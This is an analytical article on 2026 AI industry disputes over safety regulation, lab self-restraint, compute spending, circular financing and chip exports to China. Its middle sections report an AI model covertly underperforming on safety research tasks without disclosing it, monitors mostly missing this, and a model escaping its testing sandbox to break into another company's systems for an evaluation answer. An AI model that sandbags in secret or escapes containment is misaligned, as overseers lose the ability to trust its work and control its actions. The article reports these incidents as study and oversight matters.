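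Sacks called the new plan "regulatory capture" too, according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). In August he had accused Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI" (DMVs are the state offices where Americans queue for driving licenses). Kahn replied in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* (2026) that plenty of industries thrive under safety regulation. Sacks has a point about incumbents, because only a company with Anthropic's revenue can easily afford staff to write risk assessments and look after evaluators. That advantage would exist whatever Amodei's motives were.

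Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, supports most of the plan but objects to Amodei's defense of building powerful AI. Amodei describes a "Race to the Top", in which Anthropic adopts good practices and rivals copy them to compete for staff and customers. Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic is also racing to superintelligence, which pushes everyone else to hurry, and that a company could set the same good example from second place.

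### Altman and Brockman on Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic were already on bad terms when Sorkin asked Altman about Anthropic's safety in November 2026. Earlier that year the Pentagon had broken with Anthropic, which wanted its contract to rule out certain military uses, and had signed with OpenAI within hours. In a message to his staff quoted by Fortune (2026), Amodei called OpenAI's public statements "safety theater" and many of Altman's comments "straight up lies". Altman had called an Anthropic advertising campaign "clearly dishonest". But he also told CNBC that he "mostly" trusted Anthropic and thought its people "really do care about safety", in remarks reprinted in Free Press Journal's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Takes Jab At Anthropic, Says 'It’s Bad For Society'*.

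Altman was less generous on stage. Asked whether Anthropic's approach was safe, he said he didn't know, and that "they also don't really know what we're doing". He could still trust Anthropic's intentions without knowing whether its methods work. *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe* (Katz, 2026) also quotes him calling the "race dynamic in the fog of war" a bad thing and asking for "more caution, not less". His answer was mild for a competitor on the eve of Anthropic's share listing. That same day, the Center for AI Safety published a statement criticizing the risks Anthropic was taking. By the following week it had more than 1,000 signatories, including Nobel laureates, according to the center's newsletter, *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

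An outside review of Anthropic also raised doubts about its safety. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, examined the company's claim that, as of July 2026, its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. Misalignment here means a model pursuing aims that its makers did not intend. In its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026), METR's best guess was that the claim was true, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. METR called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. METR also saw examples that Anthropic had kept out of the public version, which led it to conclude that the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders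 would have thought. Limited capability becomes a weaker reason for confidence as models improve, and Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 less than three weeks after the review.

OpenAI has trouble seeing what its own models are doing. Two weeks before the summit, it published *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), about its GPT-6 Astra model. Researchers gave Astra matched coding tasks, described in one version as safety research and in the other as research to make AI more capable. The model completed about 10% of the graded items in the safety version and about 16% in the other, and did not disclose that its safety work was worse. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap. The drop was associated with ethical doubts on Astra's part, since some tasks involved work such as teaching models to evade monitoring. OpenAI thought an open refusal would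 arguably have been right in many of those cases. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behavior, and the company has not found the exact cause.

OpenAI deserves credit for publishing a result that makes it look bad. The result is also awkward for a company that might want to rely on AI to check AI, because the work that suffered was safety research.

Brockman explained why the problem may get worse. Researchers look for signs of trouble in the reasoning that many models write out as they work, but more capable models can increasingly do complicated things without writing down the steps. OpenAI will therefore need new ways to monitor them, according to InternetUA's *Небезпечна ідея* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of TechCrunch's report on the session.

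In July 2026 an OpenAI model escaped from its sandbox, a sealed-off testing environment, and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, to get an answer for an evaluation. In Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026), Altman called it OpenAI's biggest wake-up call. Brockman told Sorkin's audience that the company had temporarily moved a quarter of its production engineers from new features to safety afterward.

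The escape is a problem for the case Altman made at the 2024 summit, when he expected the serious safety concerns to come after AGI. He defended releasing models gradually so that society could adapt. McKay quotes him in *OpenAI's Altman* as saying, "We need to start while the stakes are lower." Gradual release can reveal how customers misuse a product, but it doesn't protect against a model that causes harm during testing, before release.

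Altman and Brockman also attacked the idea that people will or should gradually hand control of the future to AI. They said this idea was spreading in Silicon Valley, and Altman called it "terrible". Amodei responded a week later by denying that Anthropic favored giving political authority to AI, according to EconoTimes' *AI Leaders Debate Whether Humans Can Keep Control of Society’s Future* (2026). He was content for AI to design cancer drugs or build software from start to finish, but not to govern.

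### Limits, measurements and a joint warning

Altman's call for caution on stage followed an autumn of mixed statements about slowing AI development. In September he supported Amodei's first call for a slowdown, and *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview* (Shontell, 2026) reported that he would defy his investors if he had to pause or stop. By early October he was arguing that the world should accept some harm from AI and pushing back against Anthropic's wish to go slower, according to *OpenAI's Sam Altman says AI benefits justify accepting some risks* (Revell, 2026). These positions are easier to reconcile than the headlines suggest, because the October remarks were about scams, hacks and other misuse, which a society can survive and learn from, while losing control of a superintelligence is a different kind of risk.

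On 30 November, twelve days after the summit, Altman and Brockman published *People must remain in control of the future*, an OpenAI proposal that the labs agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved, and a lab would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one.

OpenAI's preferred measure is perplexity, which its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested a week earlier. A language model learns by predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a large body of text. Its loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that came next, and its perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A model with a perplexity of 8 is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Better models have lower perplexity, so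 a limit would be a floor that labs promised not to go below until they had met a safety milestone.

Anthropic replied on 4 December, when Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, published the company's own loss figures and offered to work on shared measures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) called loss an excellent research tool but named three drawbacks that a complete system of limits would need to make up for. Loss misses much of what makes models capable, it is easy to game, and a limit based on it would push labs toward more reinforcement learning. In this later stage of training, models learn to solve scientific problems and write code by being rewarded for success. Labs record loss before this stage begins, so a lab could stop just short of the limit and put all its extra compute into reinforcement learning. Its model would keep getting more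 capable while its official score stayed the same. OpenAI's finding about Astra makes this more worrying, because the gap between safety work and other work grew during reinforcement learning.

The plan has a bigger gap. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI did not suggest where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules.

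The next day, Anthropic and OpenAI coordinated on a dangerous discovery, even though their leaders had called each other dishonest. They announced in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (December 2026) that unreleased models at each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first, and they withheld the methods and the names of the algorithms. Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (December 2026). Cooperation was fairly easy in this case, however, because neither company gave up a product or a lead by withholding the details, or could have gained much by publishing them.

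### Self-restraint or outside checks

Altman and Amodei now agree that the race is dangerous and that labs should sometimes slow down, but they disagree about what would make a lab do so. OpenAI's plan relies on labs making similar promises, while Amodei wants a law. Altman has also backed common standards among governments, but Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sam Altman tells Politico the world "should accept some harm from AI"* that Altman and Anthropic still differed on regulation.

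Which of them is right depends on why labs race. If each lab would hold back once it was sure the others were doing the same, Altman's "fog of war" would be the whole problem, and shared measurements with trustworthy verification could solve it. But a lab may be tempted to race even when it knows its rivals have stopped, because it would gain the most from racing then. Only a penalty would deter such a lab, however good its information about its rivals.

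The evidence so far is mixed. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped a training sandbox, and said it did so "at a real competitive cost". The pause is some evidence of self-restraint, though OpenAI is the source for that claim about cost, and it released a new flagship model two months later. Reasons for doubt include the collapse of OpenAI's board in 2023 and METR's discovery that Anthropic's public evidence had made its monitoring look better than it was, which readers could not have found out for themselves.

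Outside checks are weaker while they depend on the company's permission. Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several organizations access comparable to that of its own risk staff, according to its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. But when METR studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), was that the details could help other developers go faster. That is plausible, but a company with something to hide could give the same reason.

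The case for self-restraint would be much stronger if a lab stopped at an agreed limit for months while customers waited, and could see that its rivals were keeping to their limits. If the lab instead moved the limit or redefined the measure, Amodei would have the better argument. His own plan also needs testing. Sacks's charge would be more convincing if small developers gave up because of compliance costs while the largest labs carried on as before, and less convincing if regulators stopped a training run at Anthropic.

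## AI spending and chip sales to China

A lab that slows down still has to pay for the data centers it has ordered. At the 2025 summit, Amodei told Sorkin that such orders could ruin a company even if the technology did everything its makers hoped. He also argued against selling advanced chips to China, which put him at odds with Jensen Huang, whose company, Nvidia, had just agreed to invest in Anthropic.

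### Ordering compute before the revenue arrives

Sorkin asked whether AI was in a bubble. Amodei said he felt "really solid" about the technology but worried about companies that "just make a timing error". A data center takes one to two years to build, so a lab had to decide in late 2025 how much compute it would need in 2027. He called the range of possible revenues the "cone of uncertainty". According to Sources, he said Anthropic's revenue had grown from nothing to $100 million in 2023, to $1 billion in 2024, and to between $8 billion and $10 billion by the end of 2025. He did not know whether the 2026 figure would be $20 billion or $50 billion.

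Anthropic's later accounts help quantify the dilemma. In the first half of 2026, it spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure against revenue of $16.3 billion, according to *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026). That is about 55 cents per dollar of revenue. Suppose a lab with the same ratio buys enough compute for $50 billion in revenue. It owes $27.5 billion, so if only $20 billion comes in, it is $7.5 billion short before paying staff. If it buys enough for $20 billion instead, it owes $11 billion, which it can easily afford. But if demand reaches $50 billion, it must quickly find more compute or send most of those customers to competitors.

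Amodei said that Anthropic's margins determined how much buffer it had, because a lab that spends less of each dollar on compute can survive a bigger mistake. He thought Anthropic was safer than its rivals because it sold mainly to businesses, whose spending he considered more predictable than that of consumers. He said it bought only as much compute as it could pay for "even in the 10th percentile scenario", meaning one worse than nine in ten possible outcomes. A lab that buys too many chips cannot easily recover the money by selling them. Chips last a long time, he told Sorkin, but the old ones lose value because "new chips come out that are faster and cheaper" (quoted in Perez (2025), *Anthropic CEO weighs in on AI bubble talk and risk-taking among competitors*).

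Amodei gave a more extreme example in February 2026 (Ma, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution*). If Anthropic's revenue kept growing tenfold a year, it could soon pass $1 trillion. But if a company bought $1 trillion of compute based on that forecast and took in only $800 billion, it would go bankrupt, and Amodei said "no hedge on Earth" could prevent it.

Amodei told Sorkin that some companies were "YOLOing", from the slang for "you only live once", but would not say which. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO sees a looming economic risk* notes that the two had just been discussing Altman's spending plans, and reporters took Amodei to mean OpenAI.

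### Anthropic's revenue against the forecast

*Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) gives quarterly revenue from the documents Anthropic filed before listing its shares. The last column multiplies each quarter's revenue by four.

| Quarter | Revenue | Annual rate |
|---|---|---|
| July to September 2025 | $1.4 billion | $5.5 billion |
| January to March 2026 | $4.7 billion | $18.9 billion |
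| April to June 2026 | $11.6 billion | $46.2 billion |
| July to September 2026 | $17.0 billion | $67.8 billion |

Amodei's "$8 billion to $10 billion" for 2025 must also have been an annual rate. Anthropic took in only $2.5 billion in the first nine months of 2025, so sales for the calendar year cannot have come close to $8 billion unless the fourth quarter was larger than the first quarter of 2026. As an annual rate, revenue had passed the top of his range for 2026 by the third quarter of that year. Calendar-year sales will probably pass it too, since they will total just over $50 billion if the fourth quarter only matches the third.

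Anthropic had therefore bought too little compute. In the third quarter it made an operating loss of $567 million, after a profit of $974 million in the second. It blamed this mainly on $5.0 billion of compute rented on short contracts, which cost much more than long ones, and on $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching donations. Anthropic would have paid part of the $5.0 billion under long contracts anyway, and without the donation charges it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. This supports Amodei's reasoning, because Anthropic lost some profit by buying too little but could have gone bankrupt by buying too much.

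Anthropic has since ordered far more computing power. Dina (2026), in *'We must pay Google the difference'*, put its compute commitments at $518 billion in September and described them as largely impossible to cancel. By November the total was about $900.9 billion, with $70.7 billion due within twelve months, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Open 34% Above IPO Price as Prospectus Details Infrastructure Commitments* (2026). The payments run for up to two decades, but the first year's alone slightly exceed Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue. Most of its customers have made much smaller commitments. Franzen reports that 80% of first-half revenue came from usage charges, which customers can cut, while Anthropic may have to pay for computers it leaves idle. Amodei warned in 2025 about companies that would need $200 billion a year by 2027 or 2028, and Anthropic now also needs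 either rapid growth or outside funding.

On 17 November, Anthropic planned to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, according to its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The next day, hours after Altman spoke at the summit, it priced 980 million shares at $83 (Anthropic, 2026). The banks that ran the sale then bought another 147 million, as Anthropic (2026) announced when it closed the offering. The shares Anthropic itself sold raised about $91.6 billion before fees, comfortably more than its compute bill for the coming year.

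### Circular financing

A chip supplier can also help a lab build before the lab can afford to. In this arrangement, called circular financing, the supplier invests in the lab, which spends the money on the supplier's chips. Amodei saw nothing wrong with this in principle and gave Sorkin the example of a one-gigawatt data center, which draws about as much electricity as a large nuclear reactor produces. The lab begins building with the supplier's investment, then covers its own share of the cost as its revenue grows from selling the AI that runs on the chips.

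The Sources account puts the cost of such a data center at roughly $10 billion over five years, which is probably a mistake. Nvidia estimates $50 billion to $60 billion per gigawatt, according to Fortune (2026). The newsletter may have confused the cost with Nvidia's offer to invest $10 billion in OpenAI for each gigawatt, which the investor dcahn explains in *Circular Deals & Supply Chain Dynamics*. On Nvidia's figures, that investment would cover about a fifth of the cost, and OpenAI would have to earn or borrow the other $40 billion to $50 billion.

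If the revenue comes, the supplier has sold its chips and owns part of a valuable company, but if it comes late, the supplier loses future orders just as its investment falls in value. In dcahn's view, these deals are vendor financing, in effect a discount that stimulates demand, and they expose chip companies to risks that cloud companies used to bear alone. They also make it hard for outsiders to tell how much demand for chips there would be without the suppliers' money.

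In September 2025, Nvidia and OpenAI announced that Nvidia would invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, but in the week of that year's summit Nvidia's finance chief told investors there was still no definitive agreement. The deal later shrank, and Nvidia invested $30 billion in 2026. OpenAI will therefore rely less on Nvidia's money to buy Nvidia's chips than originally planned, but it has to find the rest of the money elsewhere.

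Amodei admitted that Anthropic had made such deals, though "not at the same scale as some other players". That defense is weaker now that Anthropic, alongside its share sale, has privately sold another $26 billion of stock to Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft and an arm of the chip manufacturer TSMC. These companies make chips, supply parts for them or rent them out. Their combined investment was nearly as large as Nvidia's in OpenAI, but it made up less than a quarter of what Anthropic raised that week, and most of the money came from investors that don't sell chips.

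### The case against a bubble

Others at the 2025 summit thought the worry was overdone. Larry Fink, who runs the asset manager BlackRock, talked about revenue rising much faster than headcount. Marc Feigen, a coach to chief executives who was in the audience, told Brady that "the only bubble may be all this talk about AI bubbles."

Fink was talking about the companies that use AI, which can do well even if the companies building it go broke. Telecom companies laid far too much optical fiber in the late 1990s, and many of them went bankrupt, but the cheap capacity they left behind was very useful to everybody else. Amodei was as confident as Fink about the technology, so they disagreed less than it seemed.

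Brady's newsletter also carried a gloomier calculation from Arvind Krishna, the head of IBM, who said that companies spending $8 trillion on data centers would need about $800 billion of profit "just to pay for the interest". That implies an interest rate of 10%, roughly double what the largest technology companies pay on their bonds. At 5%, the interest would still be $400 billion a year.

Altman said in 2026 that valuations might swing but the trend would be strong, which is hard to test because he didn't say when or by how much. The next day's trading was consistent with his claim. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50, 34% above the offer price, and had dropped to about $95 by mid-afternoon, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), which called the initial public offering the largest in history. Even at the offer price, the company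 was worth about $1.5 trillion, or 22 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. The share price shows that investors will pay for AI, but it doesn't rule out a bubble, since investors also pay high prices in bubbles. Anthropic's sales are better evidence for the optimists, since revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was 13 times what it had been a year earlier.

OpenAI has published no accounts comparable to Anthropic's filings, so nobody outside the company can compare its bills with its revenue. Amodei seemed to be accusing OpenAI of recklessness, but that makes its spending harder to check than Anthropic's. In September Altman ruled out a listing in 2026, saying that "given everything happening with safety" it would be an "ill-advised moment" (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). He may also have had financial reasons. The New York Times had reported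 in June that OpenAI was leaning toward a delay, and that a major consideration was the listing of SpaceX, whose shares had jumped and then quickly tumbled.

Central banks worry most about the borrowing. The Bank of England warned in late November that the largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026, according to Reuters' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (November 2026). It called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", which makes trouble in one place more likely to spread. The European Central Bank estimated that large technology companies had over $4 trillion of commitments that do not appear as debts on their balance sheets, as EconoTimes reports. Nvidia bears some of the risk, and has also promised to support demand at the cloud company CoreWeave. Altman said two days before the summit that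 "people still trust their guarantees very much", according to ABC News' *What tech CEOs are saying about the saga around Jensen Huang’s exit* (2026). If several labs missed payments at the same time, Nvidia would have to honor its guarantees while its sales were falling.

### Huang and Amodei on China

Sorkin asked Huang in 2023 whether Nvidia should keep doing business with China. The US had just tightened its export controls, which limit the chips companies may sell there. The new rules restricted the A800 and H800, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the old ones. Huang replied, "We try to do business with everybody we can," but added that national security mattered, according to a CNBC report that Newsio (2023) reprinted. Mezha.Media reported that Nvidia would design new chips to fit the new rules.

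Bloomberg's *Nvidia CEO Says US Will Take Years to Achieve Chip Independence* (2023) also quotes him as saying that the US was "somewhere between a decade and two decades away from supply chain independence". Nvidia's products needed parts from many countries, and manufacturers in Taiwan made the most important ones. He supported the attempt to bring production to the US but thought full independence would be impractical for a decade or two.

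Amodei wanted to withhold the chips altogether. He told Sorkin in 2025 that China might use them to build AI that could outsmart the US in intelligence, defense and the economy, and that democracies had to stay ahead. In November, Nvidia and Microsoft had agreed to invest a combined total of up to $15 billion in Anthropic. Benzinga's *Anthropic CEO's View 'Hasn't Changed' On Nvidia Chip Sales To China* quotes him as saying "My view hasn't changed" and "this isn't personal." Opposing a new investor's sales in public took some nerve, but Anthropic might also benefit from a ban, because Chinese labs compete with it and chips they can't buy are available to others.

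Huang and Amodei disagree mainly about how soon China could do without Nvidia. Huang told reporters in May 2025 that the controls had failed because they pushed Chinese companies to develop their own chips. Amodei said in January 2026 that the US was "many years ahead of China in our ability to make chips" (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Huang's 2023 estimate partly supports Amodei. If the US needs at least ten years to replace its foreign suppliers, China will probably not replace its own quickly. But the comparison is loose, because Huang was talking about complete independence, and a Chinese lab needs only chips that are good enough.

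Huang prevailed at first. On the day Amodei spoke, Huang was in Washington meeting President Trump and Republican senators (Brown, 2025, *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang meets behind closed doors with Trump, then Republican senators*). Five days later, Trump said he would let Nvidia sell advanced chips to "approved customers" in China (Boak, 2025, *Trump says he’ll allow Nvidia to sell advanced chips to ‘approved customers’*). The chip was the H200, and the US government was to take 25% of the revenue. Amodei called the decision "crazy" and compared it to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea" (Bloomberg, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’*).

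The government has since tightened a different part of the controls. Chinese labs had been renting Nvidia chips in overseas data centers instead of importing them. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licenses for advanced chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (November 2026). The Business Times, in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (November 2026), cites unnamed sources who say that the Chinese lab Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this access entirely. If accurate, that estimate is strong evidence for Amodei's view that chips hold Chinese labs back, though a lab hoping for looser rules or more state support might exaggerate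 the damage.

### Huang's resignation and return

The rule came when Nvidia was without its founder. Huang had resigned as chief executive on 12 November, after press reports about his conduct raised national security questions. On 17 November, the day before the summit, the board ruled out his return, despite a petition for it signed by nearly 200,000 people, including Musk.

On stage, Altman said that "Jensen took one of the earliest big bets on us" and objected to "everybody on Earth speculating with some random theory". Brockman said that he and his wife were friends with Huang's family and had contacted them personally. He told the audience, according to Constantin, that Huang had built Nvidia to last and that OpenAI would keep working with it.

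On 23 November, Nvidia's board reversed itself and reinstated Jensen Huang. It cited input from the US government and said his return posed no national security risk, and Trump claimed credit, according to NPR's *Trump claims credit as Jensen Huang returns to Nvidia* (November 2026).

Huang told the Senate on 3 December that he now believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips, and he apologized for falling short of the company's standards, PBS News reports in *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (December 2026). In May 2025 he had told reporters there was no evidence that chips were being diverted. He maintained that Nvidia had complied with the export controls, and a Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by him or the company, according to Newsweek's *Jensen Huang hearing* (December 2026). His admission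 makes it harder to judge the controls by their results so far. If China has made progress partly with smuggled chips, stricter enforcement might slow it down. Congress was considering tougher rules in its annual defense bill on the day he testified.
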